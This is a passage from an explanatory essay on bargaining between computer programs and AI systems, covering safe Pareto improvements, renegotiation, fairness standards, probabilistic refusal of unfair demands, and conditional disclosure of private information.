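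DiGiovanni and colleagues call this group Row's Pareto meet projection. If the programs would have clashed, Row's program adds the outcomes that give Column exactly 1 and Row anything from 1 to 3. Column's program adds those that give Row exactly 1 and Column anything from 1 to 3. The only outcome in both groups gives each player 1. If the programs would instead have agreed on the harsh lottery, Row's program adds only outcomes that give Row at least 2.4 and Column exactly 1, so Row keeps its advantage.

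The main theorem (Theorem 3 in the paper) starts from any subjective equilibrium in which some player gets less than their Pareto meet minimum. If every designer adds the projection to their program, the new programs also form a subjective equilibrium under the same beliefs, and every player gets at least their Pareto meet minimum. The theorem requires three things besides the ability to mix outcomes:

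- Programs that don't renegotiate treat a renegotiation program exactly as they would treat its default.
- Each designer is certain that adding their projection won't be punished. If Row's program adds its projection, Column's program may respond by adding some of the same outcomes to its own set, but it won't otherwise change that set.
- The selection function is transitive. If the overlap gains outcomes that everyone likes at least as much as the one previously selected, the new selection is at least as good for everyone as the old one.

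The proof shows that Row's designer cannot lose by adding the projection. If Column's program accepts none of the added outcomes, the overlap and the result stay the same. If it accepts some of them and the programs already had an agreement, every new outcome in the overlap is at least as good for both players as that agreement, so by transitivity the new selection is too. If it accepts some of them and there was no agreement before, the selection function now picks one of the added outcomes, all of which are at least as good for both players as the default. The same reasoning applies to Column's designer. Once both designers have added their projections, the sets share an outcome that gives each player at least their Pareto meet minimum, and the transitive selection function cannot pick anything worse for either player.

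This shows only that designers lose nothing by adding their projections. The programs that lead to a clash may still be a subjective equilibrium. To conclude that designers will add their projections, DiGiovanni and colleagues again assume that an otherwise indifferent designer prefers the larger set.

A still more generous offer would undermine the second assumption. Suppose Row's program would accept an even lottery between slots 1 and 2, which is worth 2 to each player. Column's designer, who might otherwise have accepted slot 1 for a payoff of 1, now has a reason to remove it from their program's set so that the selection function has to choose something better for Column. Row's designer would then be worse off for having made the offer. The projection avoids this because it gives Column no more than Column would get at slot 1, unless Column was already getting more.

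Repeated renegotiation may not help either. Even if the programs renegotiate for any fixed number of rounds, with each round's outcome as the default for the next and both players better off after every round, their payoffs can still end up arbitrarily close to the Pareto meet minimum (Proposition 5 in the paper).

In the Scheduling Game, suppose there are ten rounds and Row's designer expects Column's program to hold out until the last round and then accept outcomes that give Row 2.9. Row's best reply is to concede as little as possible, so its program lets Column's payoff rise by only 0.01 a round, from 1 to 1.1. If Column's designer expects the same of Row, the two finish with at most 1.1 each, although 2 each was available throughout. These beliefs satisfy all the theorem's assumptions, so those assumptions don't imply a better general guarantee.

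### What the guarantee is worth

In the Scheduling Game, each player is guaranteed 1. Row's designer could also get 1 against a stubborn opponent by going to slot 2, so the guarantee equals what a player would get by giving in completely. But with the guarantee, a designer can demand slot 1, keep some chance of getting 3, and still get 1 if the demand fails. To get from 1 each to 2 each, the designers need a shared idea of a fair deal or a way of dealing with programs whose idea of fairness differs.

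The guarantee is weaker still when the players can divide something in any proportion. If they are dividing a pie worth 100, giving all of it to Column is efficient, since no other division helps Row without hurting Column. Row's worst efficient payoff is therefore 0, and so is Column's. The guarantee adds nothing if the players also get 0 when they fail to agree, as when a buyer and a seller walk away from a sale, or if each has something worth 10 to fall back on.

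The guarantee helps when the disagreement outcome is worse than getting nothing. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024) illustrate the theorem with such a case in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. Two countries can split a territory worth 100, but if they make incompatible demands, they fight a war that costs each of them 50 on average. The guarantee raises each country's payoff from a failed negotiation from −50 to 0, but leaves it as uncertain as before who gets the territory. Macé and colleagues give mutually assured destruction as the extreme example. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, programs of this kind avoid annihilation.

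The guarantee therefore depends as much on the shape of the set of efficient outcomes as on the severity of the conflict. It is useful in the Scheduling Game because even the loser gets something from a meeting. When the winner can take everything, the guarantee is zero, however large the prize.

### Would the other side punish the offer?

The argument for the no-punishment assumptions is that punishment would be pointless. The projection that Row's program adds never includes an outcome that is better for Column and worse for Row than what they would have had anyway, so Column's designer has nothing to gain by accepting less in response. In 2024, Macé and colleagues called the assumption "mild" and "natural" for this reason.

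They have since become less confident. In a July 2026 revision, they call the assumptions "arguably strong", and in an *Update for readers* they describe the argument above as "pretty questionable" after an objection by Lukas Finnveden. The program currently offers the projection to any program that uses conditional set-valued renegotiation, however aggressive. This offer reduces the loss from a failed demand, which can make a larger demand worthwhile.

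Suppose Column's designer can settle for an even lottery worth 2 or hold out for slot 2, which is worth 3. Row's program accepts that demand with probability *s*. If Column gets 0 when Row's program refuses, holding out is worth 3*s* on average, which is better than settling only if *s* is above ⅔. If Row's program guarantees Column 1 after a refusal, holding out is worth 3*s* + (1 − *s*), which is better if *s* is above ½. So if *s* is between ½ and ⅔, the guarantee causes Column to hold out. Row then gets 1 whether or not its program accepts the demand, instead of the 2 it would have got from the even lottery.

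The proposed repair is for Row's program to add its projection only if Column's program demands no more than it would have without that offer. A designer who raised their demands to exploit the fallback would then lose it. DiGiovanni writes that Algorithm 2, the conditional renegotiation program, "should be reworked" this way. The change looks straightforward, but he says it still needs a formal check. Until then, the theorem holds mathematically, but its second assumption is hard to defend for the program it describes.

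Another objection would remain even if the condition were carefully worded. A designer may react only to whether the other program renegotiates at all, without reading it closely enough to see exactly how it bargains. Programs that don't renegotiate could then be harsher towards all programs that do.

A designer might also demand more because they expect the fallback to be available. DiGiovanni distinguishes two standards for ruling this out. Participation independence requires a designer's demands to be the same whether or not the other side agrees to renegotiate. Foreknowledge independence requires them to be the same as if the designer had known from the start that the other side would refuse. A designer who always demands 60% of a pie meets the first standard, but fails the second if they would have demanded only 50% had they known there would be no renegotiation. Program games automatically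 meet the first standard because the designers choose without seeing each other's choices and the wrapper doesn't change the default demands. Researchers disagree about whether the second is necessary.

The assumption that designers choose their programs simultaneously fails if one of them can commit first and announce the commitment. DiGiovanni reports that in unpublished work the main argument does not seem to depend on this assumption, though he wants to check more carefully.

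### Promises that others can check afterwards

Conditional renegotiation is demanding because Row's program must establish how Column's program would have responded to programs it never faced. The desert example is demanding for a different reason, since each country must be sure that the other's representative really is treating a harmless clash as if it were a war. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, point out that such transparency seems out of reach when the decisions take place in people's minds. They look for safe Pareto improvements that rely only on promises whose breach others can detect by watching the game, so that courts or reputation can enforce them.

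One of their methods is a token game. Two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway, and each can claim its share by announcement or by sending its navy. If both make announcements, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, that country gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, they fight and each gets −10. Each country could also claim the whole seaway, but international outrage makes this a worse choice whatever the other country does.

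If each country expects to get nearly 5, no single deal will satisfy both, because the highest total available is 7. They can instead each write "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper and reveal the papers together. They promise in advance to carry out a particular lottery over the real outcomes for each combination:

| What the papers say | Payoffs in the real game | Payoffs after the promised lottery |
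|---|---|---|
| Both "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Row "navy", Column "announcement" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Row "announcement", Column "navy" | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff *v* in the real game has become 0.6*v* + 2. This doesn't change either country's preferences between its options, so the countries should write on paper whatever they would have done at sea. It also never lowers a payoff, because 0.6*v* + 2 is at least *v* for every *v* up to 5, the highest payoff either country could have had.

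The lotteries use the outrageous claims that neither country would make on its own. If one country claims the whole seaway by navy and the other claims it all by announcement, the first gets 8 and the second gets −1. Playing this outcome with probability ⅔ and its mirror image with probability ⅓ gives 5 and 2. For two "navy" papers, a fair coin toss between peaceful announcements and war gives −4 each. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for this case, which doesn't fit their own formula.)

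Token games cannot help in the Scheduling Game. Slots 1 and 2 are both efficient, so a safe improvement must leave their payoffs unchanged, including Row's payoffs of 3 and 1. The only rescaling of the form *mv* + *c* that keeps both payoffs fixed leaves every payoff the same, so a clash still gives 0. Renegotiation programs avoid this limit because they can replace the clash without changing any other outcome. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find the same advantage when players can prove what they would have done by default and promise to act on it together. A safe improvement then exists whenever the players might otherwise reach an inefficient outcome.

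*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds money to the token games. Players can promise to pay each other, to destroy some of their own payoff, or to trade with an outsider. In tests on randomly generated games, these additions made safe improvements substantially more common and larger than earlier methods did, and payments between the players helped most. Such payments don't help in the Scheduling Game, because the players' total payoff at slots 1 and 2 is already the highest possible.

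An outsider can help if the payoffs are in money. The assistants first play the Scheduling Game on paper. If the papers match, they hold that meeting and keep the proceeds. If the papers clash, they meet at slot 1 anyway and give the full proceeds of 4 to an outsider, who has paid them in advance for this chance. An outsider who thinks a clash has a probability of 10% would pay up to 0.4. Splitting 0.4 equally leaves each player 0.2 better off in every outcome, without changing the incentives to insist or give way. The two players don't need to agree on how likely a clash is, but they do need an outsider willing to pay for the chance of one.

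## How can a program resist unfair demands when ideas of fairness differ?

Two designers who want more than a guaranteed minimum need some idea of what a fair deal is. Game theorists have several precise definitions of a fair deal, and two honest designers may choose different ones.

### Two definitions of a fair deal

Suppose both players get 0 if they fail to agree, and the efficient outcomes lie on a straight line from (0, 10) to (10, 5), with Row's payoff first. If Row gets *x*, Column gets 10 − *x*/2.

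The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, is the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement outcome. Here the product is *x*(10 − *x*/2), which is largest when *x* is 10, so the solution is (10, 5).

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, starts from the most each player could gain without leaving the other worse off than under disagreement. It picks the efficient outcome that gives each player the same fraction of their own maximum. Both maxima are 10 here, so the payoffs must be equal. Solving *x* = 10 − *x*/2 gives about 6.67 each.

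Each solution has a property that the other lacks. Suppose the frontier originally turned at (8, 6) and dropped to (10, 0). The Nash solution would then be (8, 6). If the frontier improves to the full straight line, Column can get more than before wherever Row gets more than 8, and no less anywhere else. Yet the Nash solution now gives Column 5 instead of 6. Kalai and Smorodinsky criticised Nash's solution for this lack of monotonicity, as Kalai and Kalai (2011) note in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each player 6.67 on both frontiers.

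If we now rule out every outcome that gives Column more than 8, the Nash solution stays the same. Neither solution was among the outcomes removed, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution changes because Column's maximum payoff falls to 8. It now gives Column 6.15 instead of 6.67, even though both players could still get 6.67 each.

So Row's designer can defend (10, 5), Column's can defend (6.67, 6.67), and each will think the other is asking for too much. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues call this normative disagreement (*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, 2021).

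### Refusing some of the time

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests a way for programs to cope with such disagreement. He considers four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that know each other's code. Each player gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. Suppose Column's program insists on defecting in one round while Row cooperates in all four, which gives Row 9 and Column 14. Row would get more by accepting than by refusing. But if Row's program accepts, every program that reads it will make the same demand.

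Yudkowsky's rule is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under the bargain you consider fair. If Row's designer thinks (12, 12) is fair and Column's designer thinks (11, 13) is fair, their programs could settle on (10, 11). Column gets less than the 12 that Row's designer would have granted, and Row gets less than the 11 that Column's designer would have granted. Neither side gains from its own idea of fairness, and both get more than 8.

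*Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) adds probabilities, which the 2013 post doesn't use. In the game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing.

Let *f* be the payoff that Row's program considers fair for Column, and let *d* be the larger payoff that Column's program demands. If Row's program accepts with probability *p*, Column gets *pd* on average. The demand earns no more than the fair payoff if *pd* ≤ *f*, which means

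*p* ≤ *f*/*d*.

Row's program accepts with a probability slightly below this bound, so that Column does slightly worse by demanding *d* than by asking for *f*.

Suppose the pie is 10, a fair share is 5 and Column demands 6. Row's program accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so Column gets just under 5 on average and Row gets about 3.33. An equal split would give Row 1.67 more and Column only slightly more. Yudkowsky sets the probability of accepting a demand of *d* at (5/*d*)<sup>1.01</sup>, which is about 83% here. The exponent makes Column's average payoff fall slightly as the demand rises.

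On the sloping frontier, suppose Column's program demands the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome while Row's program treats the Nash solution as fair. Column would get 6.67 instead of 5, so Row's program accepts with a probability just under ¾. Each player then averages just under 5, which is 1.67 less than if Row's program had always accepted. Compared with the Nash solution, Row loses half its payoff and Column loses almost nothing. If Row's program demands (10, 5) instead, Column's program accepts with a probability just under ⅔, and the averages are about 6.67 for Row and 3.33 for Column. In both cases, the refusing player gives up much of its own payoff to keep the demanding player from profiting.

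If the demander gets *c* instead of 0 when the deal fails, the bound becomes (*f* − *c*)/(*d* − *c*), so the program can refuse less often when failure is worse for the demander. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024) applies this reasoning to Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Driving straight at someone who swerves is worth 5, a crash is worth −100, and tossing a coin to decide who swerves is worth 2 on average. A program facing a driver who never swerves should swerve with a probability just under 102/105, or about 97%.

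### Simpler policies

The table compares Row's possible policies when Column demands 6 out of 10.

| Row's policy | Column's average | Row's average | Column's best demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 6 | 4 | Nearly all 10 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | None does better than 0 |
| Refuse any offer below 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Accept a demand for 6 with probability just under 5/6 | Just under 5 | About 3.33 | 5 |

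The threshold gives Column the right incentive, but a small disagreement about fairness can prevent a deal. Yudkowsky points out that two designers who estimate the fair share at $5 and $4.99 could end up with nothing. Lowering the threshold to 4 would avoid that, but it would encourage every opponent to demand 6.

One reader of the 2024 post proposed accepting with a probability equal to the share offered. This also makes 5 the best demand, but it needlessly loses deals, since it accepts an offer of 4 only 40% of the time instead of 83%.

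People refuse unfair offers more often than Yudkowsky's rule requires. In experimental results he quotes, responders accepted 96% of $5 offers, 79% of $4 offers, 45% of $3 offers and 20% of $1 offers. A proposer who kept $6 therefore made $4.74 on average, and one who kept $9 made $1.80.

He suggests a reason why harsher refusal might make sense. Suppose most responders accept an offer of 3 with probability 70%, so that keeping 7 earns a proposer 4.90 on average, just under the 5 from an equal split. If more than one responder in 14 accepts with probability 90% instead, proposers who can't tell responders apart do better by keeping 7. A program that can't rely on opponents reading it individually therefore needs to refuse unfair offers more often than one that can.

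### Why a visible program can refuse credibly

A person offered 4 out of 10 gains 4 by accepting and nothing by refusing. Even if they have promised to refuse, a proposer who expects them to give in will ignore the promise.

In a program game, Column's program reads Row's acceptance rule before making its demand, when Row's designer can no longer change the rule. Refusing hurts Row's designer only if Column's program makes an unfair demand anyway. Others can also check the probability of refusal by reading the code, whereas a person who refuses one offer in six would have trouble proving that they were following a rule rather than acting on a mood.

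Row's program must draw its random number after Column's demand is fixed, or keep the number hidden until then. Suppose the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and accepts if it is below 5/*d*. If Column's program could see in advance that the number was 0.5, it could demand almost the whole pie and would certainly get it.

Column's designer may respond by submitting a program that rejects anything less than 9 for itself. Yudkowsky advises offering it 9 with a probability of at most 55%, because giving in every time would encourage designers to submit such programs. He makes an exception for obstacles that nobody designed. For example, it would be silly to refuse the harvest from a field because the yield was unfairly small.

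### When both programs refuse

In the ultimatum game only one player can refuse. If both can, a deal may be less likely. Suppose two programs bargaining over the sloping frontier can each accept or refuse the compromise (8, 6), which gives Row 8 and Column 6. Row's program counts 5 as a fair payoff for Column, so it accepts with probability 5/6. Column's program counts 6.67 as a fair payoff for Row, so it also accepts with probability 5/6. (Both probabilities should be slightly lower, but the difference is too small to matter here.) If the programs randomize independently, both accept only 25 times in 36, and the average payoffs are about 5.56 for Row and 4.17 for Column.

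Shared randomness removes the extra loss. If both programs use the same random draw, they accept together with probability 5/6, and the average payoffs rise to 6.67 for Row and 5 for Column. Each player's average is then exactly what the other player's program counts as fair for them.

Stuart Armstrong proposed this outcome in reply to Yudkowsky's 2013 post. It is better for both players than either of the averages that resulted when one program made a demand and the other sometimes refused. But another reader noticed that Column gets 5 whatever its program grants Row, so its designer has no reason to be generous, and a designer with the slightest wish to hurt Row would grant nothing. Under Yudkowsky's version, a program loses a little by making a more selfish claim. The reader concluded that even a tiny penalty would deter such designers.

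*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) generalizes the idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which they don't feel exploited. Fair sets resemble the sets of acceptable replacements in conditional renegotiation. Renegotiation programs protect each player's Pareto meet minimum, whereas a fair set can express a more ambitious view of what each player deserves.

### Threats that change what looks fair

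Both bargaining solutions depend on the disagreement outcome, which gives players a reason to manipulate it. Suppose Row and Column are dividing a pie of 10 and would both get 0 without a deal. The Nash solution gives each of them 5. Now Column acquires a weapon that would lower Row's payoff to −4 if the talks failed and leave Column's at 0. With *x* as Row's share, the Nash solution now maximises (*x* + 4)(10 − *x*), which gives Row 3 and Column 7. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves less, to about 4.17 for Row and 5.83 for Column. Column gains in both cases without using the weapon.

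Probabilistic refusal doesn't help if Row's program recalculates the fair division from the new disagreement outcome, because the program would then classify 7 as fair for Column and accept every time.

In 1953 Nash proposed that players first choose what they will do if talks fail, then apply his bargaining solution with the outcome of those choices as the fallback. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) develops this approach for two players who can make binding agreements and pay each other money. It cites Tennenholtz's theorem and the commitment folk theorem, which Kalai and Kalai helped prove, as reasons to look for a single recommended outcome.

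The two solutions at the start of this section give the same result if the players can pay each other. If the payoffs are in dollars, the players can choose (10, 5), the outcome with the highest total, and Row can pay Column $2.50. Both solutions then give each player $7.50.

Kalai and Kalai's cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, splits any such game into two parts. If *A* and *B* are Row's and Column's payoffs, then

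*A* = (*A* + *B*)/2 + (*A* − *B*)/2.

The first part is the same for both players, so they choose the actions that make it as large as possible. In the second part, whatever one player gains the other loses. The players calculate this part's minmax value, which is what each could secure in a pure contest, without playing it out, and use that value to decide who pays whom.

In one of Kalai and Kalai's examples, Row can either decline, which gives both players $0, or make a sacrifice, which costs Row $1 and gives Column $3. The highest total is $2, so the cooperative part gives each player $1. In the contest, Row would get (0 − 0)/2 = 0 by declining and (−1 − 3)/2 = −2 by making the sacrifice, so Row declines and the contest's value is 0. The CoCo value is therefore $1 each, which the players get if Row makes the sacrifice and Column pays Row $2.

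Suppose Row also has a third option, which is to smash something of Column's worth $4 at no benefit to Row. In the contest this is worth (0 + 4)/2 = 2 to Row, and the CoCo value becomes $3 for Row and −$1 for Column, who would have done better never to meet Row. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a forum post published under the name Diffractor, gives the general case, in which a player who could do harm that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid can demand $500 for not doing it. The post traces this to one of Kalai and Kalai's axioms, that an extra option never lowers a player's value. The axiom fails in Chicken, where a driver whose car was built without a steering wheel does well because a sensible opponent will swerve, and adding a wheel makes that driver worse off.

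In 2022 Diffractor proposed an alternative, the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". It imagines that one player moves first and that the other will respond purely in their own interest. The first player chooses an action and pays the other just enough to respond in the way that makes the total as large as possible. Let *S* be the most that a player can keep by doing this, and let *M* be the highest total payoff in the game. Averaging over who moves first gives Row

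*M*/2 + (*S*<sub>Row</sub> − *S*<sub>Column</sub>)/2,

and Column gets the rest of *M*.

In the sacrifice game, *M* is 2. If Row moves first, Column has no action to take in response, so Row can keep only its own best payoff, which is 0. If Column moves first, it can pay Row $1 to make the sacrifice and keep 2. Row's ROSE value is 1 + (0 − 2)/2 = 0, and Column's is 2. Smashing doesn't raise Row's own best payoff, so it changes nothing:

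| | Without the option to smash | With it |
|---|---|---|
| **CoCo value** | 1, 1 | 3, −1 |
| **ROSE value** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

The ROSE value is robust here because it gives Row nothing beyond its costs. A reader objected that it would let a customer pay one cent for bread that a baker had already baked, since the baker's only alternative is to throw it away. To recover the cost of the ingredients, the baker would have to agree on a price with the customer before baking.

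Diffractor also found that the ROSE value still rewards some conditional threats, such as an action that spoils every response except the one the threatener wants. The reward depends on what the threatener gains, not on how much harm they could do. When players can't pay each other, a game may have several ROSE outcomes, so they must bargain over which to use.

### Disputes about the fair point

Column's designer could write a program that reports whatever standard of fairness suits them. This achieves nothing against probabilistic refusal, because Row's program uses its own standard. If Column's program reports 7 out of 10 as fair and demands 7, it still earns just under 5 on average. The tactic becomes dangerous if Row's program adjusts its standard towards the reported one.

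False payoffs are harder to deal with. Suppose Column's designer pretends to have another offer worth 4. If Row's program believes this, it subtracts 4 from the pie, splits the remaining 6 equally and concludes that 7 is fair for Column. Before Yudkowsky proposed his rule, Armstrong had proved that no bargaining solution can always be efficient and also give players no reason to lie about their preferences. Some wasted deals may therefore be unavoidable. When Row's program knows nothing about the other side's payoffs, the 2024 post recommends refusing threats altogether.

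Refusing can also be a threat. *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum* points out that a responder can use the same formula to demand 8 out of 10, by refusing lower offers just often enough that the proposer does best by offering 8. The suggested reply is for the proposer to randomize too, offering 8 only occasionally. That stops the responder from profiting but can leave both players with very little. If two designers each think 8 is a fair share for their own program, a program facing a demand for 8 accepts it with a probability below ¼, so the demander gets less than 2 on average and the other player less than 0.5.

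The formula doesn't require 5 to be the fair amount. Two programs that both treat 8 for Column as fair could also be in equilibrium, as the folk theorems suggest. Yudkowsky treats the fair division as a kind of focal point and says that nobody has derived it from more basic principles.

A critic of the 2024 post doubts that visible refusal will deter threats at all. Whether a designer expects to receive threats or make them, they want a program that will refuse or threaten regardless of what the other side does. Each hopes the other will adapt, so both have a reason to race to commit first. The critic thinks other considerations, such as cooperation among targets, might favour the targets, but some might favour the threateners.

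Another problem arises if the demander can make a second offer. Suppose Column demands 9, which Row's program accepts with probability 5/9, and offers an equal split if refused. Column then gets about 7.2 on average. Row's program could refuse all second offers, but it would also lose deals in which the other side had learned something new. A program that can read Column's whole bargaining plan can do better by setting its acceptance probabilities so that the plan earns less than 5 on average.

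### Learners with conflicting norms

Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when separately trained AI systems have different standards of fairness. The systems learned by trial and error and did not read each other's code. One game was a repeated, lopsided version of the battle of the sexes. Meeting at one event gave the players 4 and 1, meeting at the other gave them 2 each, and missing each other gave them 0. Each choice can be defended on principle, since the first event has the higher total, the second is more equal, and tossing a fair coin between them maximises Nash's product, with average payoffs of 3 and 1.5.

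In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a similar coin-collecting game, separately trained learners usually cooperated. In the lopsided game and a lopsided version of the coin game, they did slightly worse together when they shared a standard of fairness and much worse when they didn't. Some learners in the coin game mistook a partner's different standard for defection and punished it.

Stastny and colleagues then gave each learner a set of standards instead of one. If a learner noticed that its partner was following a different standard, it picked again at random from its set. It punished only real defection. Coordination now failed only when the two sets had no standard in common. But partners could exploit a flexible learner. A learner that accepted either the highest total payoff or a more equal division always ended up with the more equal division when its partner accepted only that.

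Jesse Clifton, one of the researchers, later co-wrote the work on renegotiation programs, which look for a similar overlap. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites findings that language models acquire a tendency to bargain fairly from their initial training, with no guarantee that it will last, and that prompts to maximise reward are associated with more fairness violations. It concludes that training alone cannot ensure fair bargaining and that something must enforce the constraints during negotiation.

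## What can programs do about private information?

If Column's designer pretends to have an outside offer worth 4, Row's program cannot detect the lie by reading Column's code, because the offer is a fact about the world. A player's type is what they privately know about their own position, such as the strength of their army or the value they place on a house they want to buy. A base game with types is called a Bayesian game. Chance draws the types from probabilities that everyone knows, and each player then learns only their own type.

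### Why a deal that suits both can fail

War is a puzzle for theories of rational bargaining because it destroys something the two sides could have shared. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the example of two states dividing $100. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning everything. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any division that gives each side at least $31. More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let A win a war with probability *p*, and let war cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. Both then prefer peace if A's share is between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. This assumes that they can divide the prize and that neither likes gambling for its own sake.

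If each side is sure it would win, each values fighting at $80 and no division satisfies both. But as Fearon points out, this disagreement doesn't explain a war by itself, because the two sides could compare what they know. The explanation also has to include what stops them from doing so. A weak state gains by pretending to be strong, so a strong state can't prove its strength just by claiming it.

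Trade has the same problem. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider a seller and a buyer who each know only their own value for an object. The values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in an interval that overlaps the other's. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no bargaining procedure can then make the two trade exactly when the buyer values the object more, unless an outsider pays a subsidy or someone takes part expecting to lose.

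If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the subsidy must be at least ⅙, which equals the average gain from trade. Without a subsidy, the best procedure produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least ¼, so it misses 7 of every 16 worthwhile trades. In one such procedure, both sides name a price and trade halfway between the two if the buyer's is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with a value of 0.5 asks for about 0.58 and a buyer with a value of 0.7 offers 0.55, so they don't trade, even though both would gain at a price of 0.6.

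The theorem requires a continuous range of values. For example, if the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, they will make every worthwhile trade at a fixed price of 2.

### A war that conditional disclosure prevents

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and a war would cost each of them 0.1. A is either strong and wins with probability 0.8, or weak and wins with probability 0.4. B thinks the two are equally likely and makes a single offer, which A can accept or answer with war. War is worth 0.7 to a strong A and 0.3 to a weak one, so B has two sensible offers:

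| B's offer to A | If A is strong | If A is weak | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.7** | Peace, B gets 0.3 | Peace, B gets 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **0.3** | War, B gets 0.1 | Peace, B gets 0.7 | 0.4 |

B offers 0.3, and a strong A fights. B would offer 0.7 only if it thought the probability that A was strong was above ⅔. The war wastes 0.2 in total, so both would have been better off if a strong A had received any share between 0.7 and 0.9.

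If A is strong, it could let B's inspectors see its army. But suppose the inspectors would also learn how to fight that army, which would lower A's chance of winning to 0.6. War would then be worth only 0.5 to A, so B would offer 0.5. A does better by keeping its army hidden and fighting, which is worth 0.7.

A can submit a program that reads B's program first and discloses A's strength only if B's program is bound to concede 0.72 to a strong A, whatever else B's program learns. B's designer gains by submitting a program that concedes 0.72 on proof of strength and offers 0.3 otherwise. When A is strong, A then gets 0.72 instead of 0.7 and B gets 0.28 instead of 0.1, which raises B's average from 0.4 to 0.49. A weak A still gets 0.3. Not disclosing now reveals that it is weak, but this doesn't reduce its payoff because B was already offering 0.3, which only a weak A accepts.

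The example simplifies one from DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023). In the original, inspectors who assess the army also learn which of two places is its weak point, and the other country can attack that place whether or not there is a war. The other country's program therefore has to commit both to making an acceptable offer and to not attacking the weak point.

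### Which outcomes conditional disclosure can sustain

DiGiovanni and Clifton model this kind of bargain as a commitment game. Each player learns their type and then submits a device with two parts. One part reads the other players' devices and determines which of those players to disclose the type to. The other part reads the same devices and a shared random signal, then selects an action, which can depend on any types disclosed to it. Disclosure is verifiable, so a device can withhold the player's type but cannot misreport it.

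Their folk theorem states that a combination of payoffs, one for each type of each player, can arise in equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions:

- It is feasible. Some rule for choosing everyone's actions, which may use shared randomness and everyone's true types, gives each type that payoff on average.
- It is interim individually rational. For each player *j*, the others have a joint punishment, which may depend on their own types but not on *j*'s, such that no type of *j* can average more than its equilibrium payoff against it.

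In symbols, the second condition requires a single punishment *τ* such that, for every type *t<sub>j</sub>*,

*x<sub>j</sub>*(*t<sub>j</sub>*) ≥ max *E*[*u<sub>j</sub>*(*t*, (*a<sub>j</sub>*, *τ*))],

where *x<sub>j</sub>* is the equilibrium payoff, the maximum is over *j*'s actions *a<sub>j</sub>*, and *E* averages over the other players' types. This is the minmax condition of the earlier folk theorems, adapted to players who don't know one another's types. One punishment has to work against every type of *j* because a player who deviates may not have disclosed theirs.

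The proof again uses devices that recognise one another. If all the devices are the expected ones, they share their players' types and play the agreed actions. If one player submits a different device, the other devices punish that player without revealing their own players' types. The deviator must then respond without knowing those types, as the second condition assumes, and so cannot gain. Each player submits the same device whatever their type, so the choice of device reveals nothing about the player's type.

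In the war example, A can secure 0.7 by fighting if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and B averages 0.3 if A always fights. The theorem therefore allows any peaceful arrangement that gives a strong A at least 0.7 and a weak A at least 0.3, as long as the two shares total at most 1.4. Shares of 0.72 and 0.3 qualify, but so do shares of 0.9 and 0.5, which leave B with an average of only 0.3. Private information no longer has to cause a war, but the designers still have to settle on one of these arrangements.

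### Programs that simulate each other and still finish

Devices that recognise only exact copies are as brittle as the copy-matching program. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct a program that responds to how other programs behave. It extends Oesterheld's simulating program, which, with a small probability ε, cooperates without simulating the other player, so that the chain of simulations ends. That isn't enough when players have private information, because the agreed action may depend on the other player's type, which the program must learn before it can take that action.

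One proposed program decides whether to disclose its private information and how to act, and it may simulate the other program's decisions on both. The programs share a separate random number between 0 and 1 for each level of simulation. A program can read the numbers for its own level and the next one down, but it can't tell how deep its own level is. If it could detect that it was being simulated, it could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

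With two players, the program decides whether to disclose like this:

1. If the number for its own level is below ε, it discloses outright.
2. Otherwise it simulates the other program's disclosure and action, and discloses if the other program discloses and plays its part of the agreement.

(A further rule lets players who are punishing someone share their types, which matters only in larger groups.) It chooses its action like this:

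1. If the number for the next level is below ε, it runs the other program's disclosure routine but cuts it off if it tries to simulate anything. It plays the agreed action if the routine discloses and punishes if it doesn't.
2. Otherwise it runs the disclosure routine in full and punishes if the other program doesn't disclose.
3. If the other program does disclose and the number for its own level is below ε, it plays the agreed action outright.
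4. If neither number is below ε, it simulates the other program's action too, and plays the agreed action only if the other program does.

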